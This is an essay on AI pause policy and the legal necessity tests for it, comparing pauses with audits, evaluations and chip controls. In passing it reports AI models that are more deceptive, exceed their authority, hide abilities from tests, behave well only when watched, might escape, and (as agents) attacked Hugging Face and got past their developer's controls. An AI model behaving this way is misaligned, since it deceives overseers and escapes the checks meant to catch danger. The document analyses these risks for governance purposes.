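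In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. A bad test result would therefore stop Anthropic only when it was far enough ahead to pause with little disadvantage. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this.

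Both changes let competition weaken the promise, as critics of self-regulation would expect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the public should let the industry police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The best evidence for this view is that a bad test result has stopped a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to withhold a product that misleads its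 customers. Stopping for a danger that fell mainly on other people, while a rival was gaining, would be a harder test of the commitment.

Supporters of conditional pauses largely accept that voluntary promises are weak, and now ask for common rules. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for shared standards. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

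A standards body would need enforcement powers as well as tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as requiring companies to fix the problems testers find. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. An AI body that copied only FINRA's testing role would leave companies to decide whether to stop.

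### When the trigger is the test in doubt

Even a law that bound every company would have the same weakness as Anthropic's draft bill, because the pause would never start if the tests missed the danger. If the tests caught half of all dangerous models, a perfectly enforced conditional pause would stop only that half, so the pause cannot serve as a backup for weak tests.

80,000 Hours likes the logic of such checkpoints because a company that could show its model was safe would lose almost no time. But it concludes that today's tests aren't good enough to support them. It adds that a checkpoint usually comes when a model is already close to dangerous, and by then someone could steal the model or it might try to escape.

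Drawing the line earlier helps with both problems but causes more false alarms. It helps little against a model that hides its abilities, since such a model can stay below any line based on its performance.

A better rule would require developers to stop whenever they cannot demonstrate control, even if no test has found danger. OpenAI already does this on a small scale. According to Help Net Security, if an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because developers must stop when in doubt, poor tests lead to more pauses instead of fewer.

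OpenAI's November proposal applies a similar rule to whole generations of models, because its first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor them. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Testers could measure perplexity without having to imagine every dangerous task. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

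The reversed rule brings this view close to *Declare and Justify*, in which Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt a developer that couldn't justify its assumptions. It might also require a pause much sooner than its supporters expect. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It released the model anyway, citing better alignment results and additional monitoring. A rule that made reliable monitoring a condition of going further would have required someone to decide whether that was good enough, a decision OpenAI made itself in September.

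## The view that a pause is no more dependable

Critics of a pause argue by symmetry that if a regulator discounts audits because they are unproven, it must discount a pause for the same reason. No government has ever made an industry stop training frontier models, so nobody knows how well a government could enforce a pause.

The argument matters because the necessity test should compare a milder measure with what a pause would achieve in practice. Suppose that models nobody has trained yet account for 90% of the risk, that developers within the government's reach account for 80% of that, and that a pause would stop three-quarters of their dangerous work. The pause would then prevent 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54%, of the risk. Audits and evaluations would only have to match that, which is much easier than preventing the 90% that a pause would if everybody obeyed it.

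The critics are right that a regulator cannot fully rely on a pause or on audits and evaluations, but one may be more dependable than the other. They share some weaknesses, since a developer who hides a training run from a pause would hide it from auditors too, and a licensing authority needs the same registers of chips and data centres as a government enforcing a halt. But a pause gives developers a stronger reason to cheat, because a company that submits to an audit can usually carry on with its business.

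### Evasion and relocation

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in a 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises. She predicted that illegal labs would use computers in countries that hadn't joined the pause, and that the least cautious researchers would work for foreign labs, often without leaving home. She also expected legal labs to build models that were as powerful as the banned ones but fell outside the definition of "frontier" on a technicality.

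Most proposals try to prevent evasion of a pause by controlling chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so governments could track new ones fairly easily. Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. They also become more useful to anyone evading a pause as developers learn to spread one training run over several sites.

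A lab facing a stop in one country can also move to another, and a company that pauses alone loses its place without making the world safer, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Chinese labs learn from the Americans' released models, published ideas and stolen secrets, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

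That estimate is for a slowdown. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would have little new to copy, but even a 14-month lead would run out long before a ten-year pause ended. A long pause therefore depends on China joining it.

If China did join, each country would still worry that the other was cheating. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power would keep growing during the pause even if everyone complied, so the later a country began to cheat, the less time it would need to catch up with the most advanced AI.

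For example, suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for five months, and a government can hide 2% of its chips from inspectors. If it has two million chips, it can hide 40,000 and finish the run in about a year. If its stock doubles during the pause, it can hide 80,000 and finish in about six months, so the other side has half as long to notice.

### Better methods and a rush at the end

Training also takes less computing power as researchers find more efficient methods. A ban on large training runs might slow this research but wouldn't stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accepts that authorities might have to restrict progress in algorithms as well as computing power.

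Such a restriction would be hard to police. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors could review the code that runs on chips they monitor, but not research in secret data centres. A lab could also have an existing AI model do the research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to watch nearly every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was doing this.

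If chips and methods improve while training is paused, developers can use all the gains at once when it restarts. AI would improve suddenly, and researchers would have less chance to find problems in weaker models first. People in the field call this build-up of unused gains a compute overhang. It was one of the main reasons nobody in the 2023 debate defended a simple six-month pause.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which whether a pause helps depends on its timing. The model includes a risk for each month that a lab holds a system of a given ability, and another for each step up to a stronger system. During a pause the lab still holds its current system, so the monthly risk adds up. Afterwards the lab has more computing power, so it moves faster and spends less time with the more dangerous systems that follow.

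In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e⁻ᴴ, where H is the total hazard, so the net reduction of 0.173 multiplies that chance by about 1.19. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the total hazard, because the lab holds a more dangerous system during the wait.

This result counts against a conditional pause, which starts late by design. But it assumes that the risk of each step rises only in proportion to the speed of development. If the risk rises faster than that, the rush after an early pause could cancel the pause's benefit.

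### Models that already exist

A pause on training would leave existing models in use, and criminals could still misuse them. It also wouldn't help with models that somebody has already copied. As *We need a hardware moratorium now* notes, leaked weights are equivalent to openly published ones, because nobody can recall them and anyone who has them can strip out the safety training. *The Closing Window* rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. Milder measures have an advantage here, because audits can check how well a company guards its existing models and a pause on training doesn't address that.

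Existing models can also help build their successors. *AI breakout time* borrows a term from nuclear diplomacy for the time a cheater needs, after breaking an agreement, to build what the agreement was meant to prevent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year. Stronger models speed up AI research more, so a pause that permits them leaves other countries less time to react to a breach. A pause therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer a government waits to start it.

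### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The pauses that companies made in 2026 were short, and each company decided what its pause covered. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI "paused AI training for new models" but had resumed by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). OpenAI said that it had stopped only the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release, for two weeks, and had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

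OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI may have used the pause to improve its security, but the pause didn't settle whether the model was safe to release.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after its agents had once more got past its controls. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and suspended their use of tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left the company to judge its own safeguards.

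Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks covered only pretraining. The public knows about these pauses mainly from the companies' announcements. Embedded assessors could in principle confirm that a company had stopped, but OpenAI made no promise to admit any until September, after its first pause had ended.

These episodes are weak evidence of how well a compulsory pause would work, because nobody was trying to evade them. They do show that a company can stop a large training run at short notice and restart it within weeks, and that a pause can leave out a lot even when headlines call it a halt to training.

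The US government has also shown that it can restrict an AI model quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access to Claude Fable 5, then its newest model, by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The model went offline three days after its launch, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. But the letter applied to a finished model, and customers notice at once when one disappears. A ban on training would be harder to check, because training happens inside the company.

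### What Washington and Beijing want

The strongest evidence that a pause would be undependable is that neither of the two governments that matter most wants one. According to the Los Angeles Times, Donald Trump dismissed the risks in September and argued that the United States must keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. He said that existing laws stop companies from creating dangerous technologies and punish them for the damage their products do. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for the companies to "self-police".

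Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about advanced AI, which Reuters reported that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Talks about incidents could lead to talks about limits, but neither government announced any limit on training. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI. Nautilus reported in the autumn that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

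If a pause had to start today, a realistic regulator would therefore give it very little credit. The same political objection applies to compulsory licensing, which Washington hasn't adopted either. It applies less to voluntary audits, which the White House accord already includes, though companies can ignore these. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the hard questions about restraint are about what is feasible in practice, especially between countries, but that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

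### The pause on gain-of-function research

An earlier American pause on dangerous research has already ended. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or help them spread through the air. The government also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

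The pause halted 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and the health department introduced a new review for such grants. By early 2019 two well-known projects on making bird flu spread more easily between ferrets had permission to resume.

The pause therefore kept about half of the halted projects from continuing with federal money for three years, and gave officials time to design the review. It did not bind researchers with private or foreign funding, or cover work that officials judged to be outside its definition. In 2016 NIH staff questioned whether the pause covered an NIH-funded project in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. They accepted that the hybrids were not reasonably likely to be more dangerous, and the work went ahead.

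As far as anyone knows, the gaps in this pause came from its exemptions and its definition, not from secret laboratories. The government could rely on compliance because it was paying for the research. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government would need some other means of control. The most developed proposal is to control their chips.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". Fithian and Holliday, who want training to stop for about ten years, are two of its authors. The plan relies on the difference between training a model and inference, which means running a model that somebody has already trained. It has three parts:

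1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. Chipmakers produce inference-only chips instead, which run finished models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Governments could also make these chips run only approved models.
3. Governments find and register the existing training chips, check that nobody is training new models on them, and phase them out as the new chips arrive.

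Some inference-only chips have a single model permanently built into them. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip made by the startup Taalas, with Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B built in. Taalas claims that the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, a leading general-purpose AI chip, but no independent tester had published results. Such chips are a poor investment while companies replace their best models every few months. In an article in Mint, Fithian, Holliday and a third author of the plan argue that a pause would make them more attractive, because the approved models would stay in use for longer.

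The plan is feasible because so few companies make the necessary equipment. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible because it would have to be so large and complex.

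Fithian argues that training in violation of a pause would be hard to hide because of its scale. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, that is more than 100 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. To go well beyond Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade inspectors that they were all being used for inference. Companies also create records when they make the chips, sell them and claim them as business expenses for tax.

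The plan would also deal with the growth in computing power that weakens Plan A. The stock of training chips would shrink during the pause, so a cheater would have fewer to hide. Developers would also have less spare hardware for a rush when the pause ended, although they could still save up better algorithms.

Several parts of the plan are unproven. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away, and warned that some chips designed for inference could probably be converted to training easily. Governments would also need a nearly complete census of existing chips. Fithian says the tools for checking what those chips are doing will probably take some time to become reliable. The authors also assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be sure the other is pausing.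 Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

The authors expect the agreement to last because a country that cheated would lose the future benefits of the pause once the other side resumed training. Suppose cheating would bring a government an immediate gain of 10, while the pause is worth 2 a year. A patient government that values each year at 90% of the one before would value the future pause at 2 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 18, and would keep to it. At 70%, a government would value it at 2 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 4.7, and would cheat. The patient government would also cheat if it had only an even chance of being caught, because its expected loss would fall to 9, less than the gain of 10.

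The paper acknowledges that American and Chinese leaders may lack the necessary patience. The calculation also assumes that cheaters will have to live with the consequences. But if the first country to build a superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else, it wouldn't need to fear the end of the agreement.

### Visible and silent failures

The best reply to the argument from symmetry is that a failing pause is easier to detect than a failing evaluation. Anyone who breaks a pause on a large scale needs chips, electricity and buildings, which inspectors can check. An evaluation that misses a dangerous model produces the same report as it would for a safe one. A government that enforces a pause can therefore discover violations and respond, while one that relies on tests may not learn that they failed until the harm happens.

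A pause only works if inspectors can see what the chips are doing. The Los Angeles Times notes that companies could go on serving customers during a pause. That uses electricity too, so a company that secretly resumed training might show no unusual rise in its electricity use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers during a temporary pause. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would put American and Chinese inspectors inside the labs, where they could read staff messages and work logs. The inspectors wouldn't need any new technology, but each government would have to let a rival's officials into its most valuable companies.

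Secret training runs also become harder to detect as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that the computing power needed to match Astra halves every year. A run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 chips in five years and about 100 in ten, which would use less electricity than a supermarket. Efficiency might improve more slowly if nobody could run large experiments, and a cheater who matched Astra would only have a model that the world already had. But the hardwired pause proposal acknowledges that the pause's length depends on the pace of these gains, and that a small model trained on one computer may be impossible to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that secret chip factories would become feasible, since a cheater could make do with simpler chips.

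Some breaches of a pause would go unnoticed from the start, such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery of a better training method. Failures of testing can become visible without a catastrophe, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The difference in visibility is therefore greatest between a secret attempt to train a much larger model, which would be hard to conceal in the first years of a pause, and a model that hides its abilities from testers.

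When a breach is visible, somebody still has to respond to it, and an agreement can collapse even if nobody breaches it. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018.

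## What courts require of an alternative whose effect is uncertain

Audits may miss dangerous models, and some AI development may continue despite a pause. Nobody yet knows how serious either problem would be. When the evidence is inconclusive, the result of the necessity test depends on who has to prove what. Courts have had to settle this in disputes over asbestos, alcohol, the pandemic and pornography. Their rulings offer several ways to treat a safeguard that nobody has properly tested, though they wouldn't decide a case about AI.

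### A ban on asbestos

France banned asbestos from January 1997, with temporary exceptions where no safer material could do the job. Canada, a large asbestos exporter, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let a country restrict trade when this is "necessary" to protect human life or health. The WTO ruled against Canada in *EC – Asbestos* (2001).

Canada argued that France could have chosen a milder measure, "controlled use", in which builders would go on using asbestos cement but with tools and working practices that keep the fibres out of people's lungs. Letting AI training continue under audits is similar, because the hazardous activity goes on and the government relies on a safeguard.

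WTO members may choose their own level of health protection, and France had chosen a "halt" to the spread of asbestos-related risks. The WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, therefore held that France could not reasonably be expected to adopt an alternative that would let the same risk continue. Canada argued that an alternative could be ruled out only if it was impossible to carry out. The Appellate Body disagreed, and also considered how far the alternative would serve the aim and how important the aim was. The more vital the aim, the more readily it would accept a measure as necessary.

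Canada also wanted the WTO to quantify the risk. The Appellate Body held that a risk "may be evaluated either in quantitative or qualitative terms". It accepted evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, another cancer, and that scientists had found no safe level of exposure for either. This rule would help a government defending an AI pause, since nobody can give a well-founded probability of catastrophe. The government would still need evidence of what the danger is and how it could come about.

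The WTO panel that first heard the dispute found that the efficacy of controlled use in general "remains to be demonstrated". It also had evidence that the method could fail. Even where people applied controlled use more reliably, exposure could stay high enough to leave a significant risk of disease, and the method was especially doubtful for building workers and people doing repairs at home, the main users of asbestos cement. The Appellate Body relied on both findings. Supporters of a pause can therefore cite the ruling to show that doubtful efficacy counts against an alternative, but it doesn't establish that a lack of evidence alone would have been enough to reject one.

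The analogy is also limited because nobody could seriously dispute that asbestos was hazardous. All four scientific experts the panel consulted agreed that asbestos cement endangers health, and international bodies had recognised chrysotile, the type of asbestos at issue, as a carcinogen since 1977. The only doubt was about the safeguard, whereas with frontier AI it is also uncertain whether the next models will be dangerous at all. French builders could also switch to other fibres, which the evidence suggested were less dangerous, but a developer under a pause has only existing models.

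A government that chooses a "halt" as its aim can reject almost any alternative. If it will accept no risk at all from new frontier models, no test can match a ban on them, just as no alarm can match a closed hostel. But the government's own measure must also be able to achieve the halt. The Appellate Body thought the French ban was clearly "apt to achieve" one. A pause that prevented 54% of the risk, as in the earlier example, would not, so the government could claim only a large reduction, which a good set of tests might also achieve.

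### Safeguards that are hard to police, and safeguards already in use

In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), Canada and Norway challenged the European Union's ban on most seal products, which the EU defended as a response to public moral concern about cruel hunting. They proposed that the EU instead admit products certified as coming from hunts that met animal-welfare standards. The WTO panel found that this alternative was not reasonably available, and the Appellate Body agreed. Inspectors would have had trouble checking how hunters killed each animal at sea or on the ice, and a laxer scheme would have let in products from seals that had died cruelly.

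An audit certificate for an AI model has a similar weakness if the auditor can't observe what matters. A laboratory is easier to inspect than a hunt on drifting ice, but a model that behaves well only during tests would pass even if an inspector were present throughout. The objection is weaker for misuse, and it also applies to any part of a pause that inspectors can't check, such as research on better training methods.

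In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the proposed alternative was already in use and worked to some extent. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry dengue. The European Communities argued that Brazil could instead collect and dispose of waste tyres more effectively. The Appellate Body found that disposal complemented the ban, and that replacing one with the other would have weakened the whole policy.

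Supporters of a pause could say the same about audits, which a government would also need during a pause to protect existing models and verify that training has stopped. But by this reasoning, almost any ban would count as necessary as long as the government also did something milder. The Appellate Body guarded against that by requiring the ban itself to contribute materially to its aim. Brazil didn't have to measure the ban's contribution, and could rely on reasoning from well-supported hypotheses, because some policies take years to show results. A government could defend a pause the same way without testing it first, provided it had evidence for each step of its reasoning, including enforcement.

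Both bans passed the necessity test, but the EU and Brazil each lost part of its case because of exemptions. The EU had treated Inuit hunts in different countries unequally, and Brazil had let in retreaded tyres from its South American trading partners. A government that paused foreign and commercial projects but exempted its own could face a similar complaint.

### What a European government must prove

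The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a government that restricts trade to justify the restriction, but not to prove that no other conceivable measure could do as well. The court held this in *Commission v Italy* (2009, case C-110/05), which concerned an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers, imposed on grounds of road safety. The judges accepted that other measures might also provide some level of safety, but held that Italy could choose a simple general rule that drivers would understand and police could easily enforce.

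A pause on all training above a set amount of computing power is a simple rule of that kind, and it is easier to check than whether a model is dangerous. It is harder to check than Italy's rule, though, because a police officer can see a trailer but not what a data centre is computing.

The court demanded more evidence in *Scotch Whisky Association* (2015, case C-333/14). Scotland had passed a law setting a minimum price per unit of alcohol, and the drinks industry said that higher taxes would restrict trade less. The judges repeated that a government need not disprove every alternative, but said it must support its own measure with appropriate evidence or analysis, which the national court must examine objectively. The national court could consider scientific uncertainty about the policy's effects, and that the law would expire after six years unless the Scottish Parliament renewed it.

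In 2017 the UK Supreme Court upheld Scotland's minimum price for alcohol because a tax would have targeted cheap, strong drink less effectively. Scotland's evidence included a University of Sheffield model of how drinkers would respond to the new prices, so judges can accept modelling of a policy that a country hasn't yet tried. A government defending a pause would need something comparable, such as an estimate of how many training runs the pause would stop. Its case would be stronger if the law expired unless parliament renewed it.

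### Germany's higher bar for the alternative

In April 2021, during the third wave of COVID-19, Germany adopted a law that limited private meetings and imposed a night curfew wherever new infections passed 100 per 100,000 people in a week. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) upheld both restrictions. It applied quite different standards to the government's measure and to the alternatives.

A government measure is suitable if it could possibly advance its aim, even without unequivocal evidence that it works. A milder alternative rules out the measure only if it is "clearly established" that the alternative is equally effective in every respect. The Federal Constitutional Court applied this test to masks, distancing and ventilation as alternatives to restrictions on meeting. These lower the risk of infection, but the court found no reliable evidence that they lower it as much as not meeting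 at all, and people might not follow the rules properly. Vaccination could not replace the restrictions either, since only 6.9% of the population had received both doses.

Under this standard, an untested pause could pass the suitability step because it might work, while untested audits would fail as an alternative because nobody had shown they work as well. Critics who say a regulator must discount both measures equally for uncertainty would object, and the unequal treatment does favour whatever the government has already chosen. It makes more sense if the steps of the review serve different purposes. Courts use the necessity step to remove plainly pointless restrictions, and they consider doubts about how much a restriction achieves at the balancing step.

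An alternative must also actually be milder than the measure it replaces. The Federal Constitutional Court thought that checking private gatherings at night would have been as suitable as the curfew, but the police would have had to enter people's homes, so the checks would have been no milder. The most thorough AI audits could have a similar problem. If an audit can be as effective as a pause only by giving inspectors every staff message and a record of what every chip is doing, companies might find it about as intrusive as the pause itself.

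The German law was also conditional, applying only where infections exceeded a stated threshold. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this trigger because the infection rate gave the earliest warning of what hospitals would face and a public institute published it every day. Nobody has such an indicator for dangerous AI. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Evaluation results are more closely related, though evaluations can miss dangers.

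The same law admitted only pupils who took two tests a week, and closed schools at a higher infection rate. In *Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to school education for the first time but upheld the closures.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that a government may not simply resolve doubts about the facts against the people whose rights it restricts. But when the government is protecting weighty interests and reliable knowledge is hard to get, judges defer to the legislature and ask only whether its forecast was tenable. Over time, a government that could find out more but doesn't becomes less entitled to rely on its original forecast.

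The restrictions lasted about two months. A ten-year pause on AI would last about 60 times as long. Under this reasoning, the government would have to use that time to find out whether the pause was working and whether tests had become good enough to replace it. If it blocked that research, its legal case would weaken every year.

### The risk that everyone must accept

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already considered how much safety a state must demand of a dangerous technology. The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar had sued to stop it. The court upheld the law under which the authorities had licensed the plant.

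The law required every precaution that current science and technology made necessary, but allowed a licence even if nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. Rybski describes this residual risk as one that each citizen must accept as part of living in a society, if the legal framework meets the ruling's conditions. One condition is that the tolerable probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm becomes more serious.

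This helps developers by rejecting the strict demand for proof of safety, but only if their safeguards make an accident very unlikely. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail, but nobody can give a comparable figure for AI evaluations.

Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, describes how the same court treated the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The judges wrote that current scientific knowledge must completely rule out "a disaster of apocalyptic magnitude". Kersten concludes that such a disaster may remain possible in theory, provided the state has effectively eliminated the chance of it happening.

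The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) nonetheless found the complaint inadmissible because the woman who brought it had not substantiated it sufficiently. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", and that scientists overwhelmingly thought the experiments safe. People who fear AI, by contrast, can describe how a catastrophe might happen, and many AI researchers give it a probability well above zero. By the standard in the collider case, it would be hard to call that an unavoidable leftover risk.

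Both cases were about whether the government had to forbid something, whereas the necessity test is about whether it may. A government can choose to stop a technology even when it isn't obliged to. The Kalkar reactor, for example, never went into service, because the state of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the last permits and the federal government gave up on the project in 1991.

### The opposite rule in American speech cases

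American courts have sometimes put the whole burden of proof on the government. In 1996 Congress required cable companies to scramble sex channels completely or show them only late at night, because pictures and sound sometimes leaked into homes that had not subscribed. Under a milder measure that was already law, any household could ask its cable company to block a channel. Fewer than one in 200 had done so, and the government took this as proof that blocking on request didn't work.

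When a challenger offers a plausible and less restrictive alternative to a law that restricts speech because of its content, the government must prove that the alternative would be ineffective. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the alternative was to let households ask their cable operator to block a channel. Few had asked, perhaps because few knew about the option or few had a serious problem with leaking signals. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government had not proved the alternative ineffective.

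Evidence about AI audits could be just as ambiguous. If audits stop almost no releases, the audits may be weak, the law may have given auditors too little access, or few of the models may have been dangerous. Under the *Playboy* rule, a government defending a pause would have to show that well-funded audits with full access would still fail. General doubts about evaluations would probably not be enough.

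In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a law that threatened criminal penalties for commercial websites that let children see sexual material. The alternative was filtering software that parents could install. The Court acknowledged that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones, but it compared them with what the law would achieve in practice. One witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, where American prosecutors could do little but filters would still work. A commission that Congress had set up also rated filters as more effective than age checks. The government hadn't shown that filters would work less well than the law, so the justices kept the law on hold.

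This is the symmetry argument about pauses and audits, applied to foreign websites instead of foreign developers. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because the United States could negotiate a pause with the few countries that have frontier developers but could not have negotiated similar restrictions with every country that hosts websites.

The rule covers a narrow set of cases. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court used a less demanding standard to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. A pause would probably face the rational-basis test, under which a challenger has to rule out every reasonable justification for the law and Congress needs no evidence. The U.S. government would therefore have to prove almost nothing if judges treated the pause as ordinary economic regulation, but a great deal if they treated it as a restriction on speech.

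### Who loses when nobody knows

Suppose a government imposes a pause, developers propose audits instead, and neither side has evidence of how many dangerous models the audits would catch.

| Standard | Who must show what | Likely result at the necessity step |
|---|---|---|
| WTO, *EC – Asbestos* | The government shows a real hazard and that no available alternative meets its chosen level of protection | The pause survives if the hazard is established, which is the weak point for AI |
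| EU Court of Justice | The government supports its own measure with evidence or analysis but need not disprove every alternative | The pause survives if the government can show that it would probably work |
| Germany, pandemic order | The alternative must clearly be equally effective | The pause survives |
| US, content-based speech restrictions | The government proves that a plausible alternative would be ineffective | The pause falls |
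| US, rational basis | The challenger rules out every reasonable justification | The pause survives, though the court wouldn't really be applying a necessity test |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the differences come from the burden of proof. Each rule seems to protect against the mistake its judges feared most. American judges in the speech cases worried that a government would silence lawful speakers on a hunch, and the WTO was dealing with a substance that kills people. Anyone who invokes the American rule against a pause assumes that a needless pause is worse than a missed danger, while anyone who invokes the German rule assumes the opposite. Both assumptions need their own argument, since neither follows from the fact that audits are unproven.

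### From necessity to balancing

Outside the American speech cases, then, courts will usually not accept unproven audits as an equally effective alternative to a pause. Even well-tested audits would not qualify if they were slightly less effective than a pause, like the licensing scheme that would prevent nine disasters in ten.

The test is strict because otherwise judges could strike down a law when a slightly less effective alternative was much less burdensome. They would then be deciding how much safety the country should give up while appearing only to compare facts. The strict test leaves that choice to the balancing step, where judges make it openly.

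Israel's Supreme Court separated the necessity test from the balancing step in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about the route of the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank. Retired officers had proposed a route that would take less land from Palestinian farmers. The court accepted the army's claim that its own route was safer, so the alternative was not equally effective and the army's route passed the necessity test. But at the balancing step, the court, in an opinion by Aharon Barak, cancelled most of the disputed section because the extra security was small compared with the extra harm to the villagers.

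The same move changes how much the reliability discount matters. Suppose again that a pause would prevent 54% of the risk, and that a regulator credits tests and audits with their expected effect of 50%. The pause passes the necessity test by four percentage points, and at the balancing step the government has to justify halting an industry for a gain of four points. A regulator who gives the unproven measures no credit would reach the same result on necessity but would put the gain from the pause at 54 points. So the dispute over whether unproven measures count for nothing has little effect on the necessity test here but could decide the balancing.

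After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German parliament set a final shutdown date for every nuclear power station, and eight reactors immediately lost their right to produce electricity. According to Kersten, the government's ethics commission had found that the risks of nuclear power were unchanged and only people's perception of them had changed. When the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) weighed the closure, it did not object on this ground. It held that much depends on political assessment and public acceptance when a technology has a tiny chance of an enormous accident, so parliament could react to an event that revealed no new danger.

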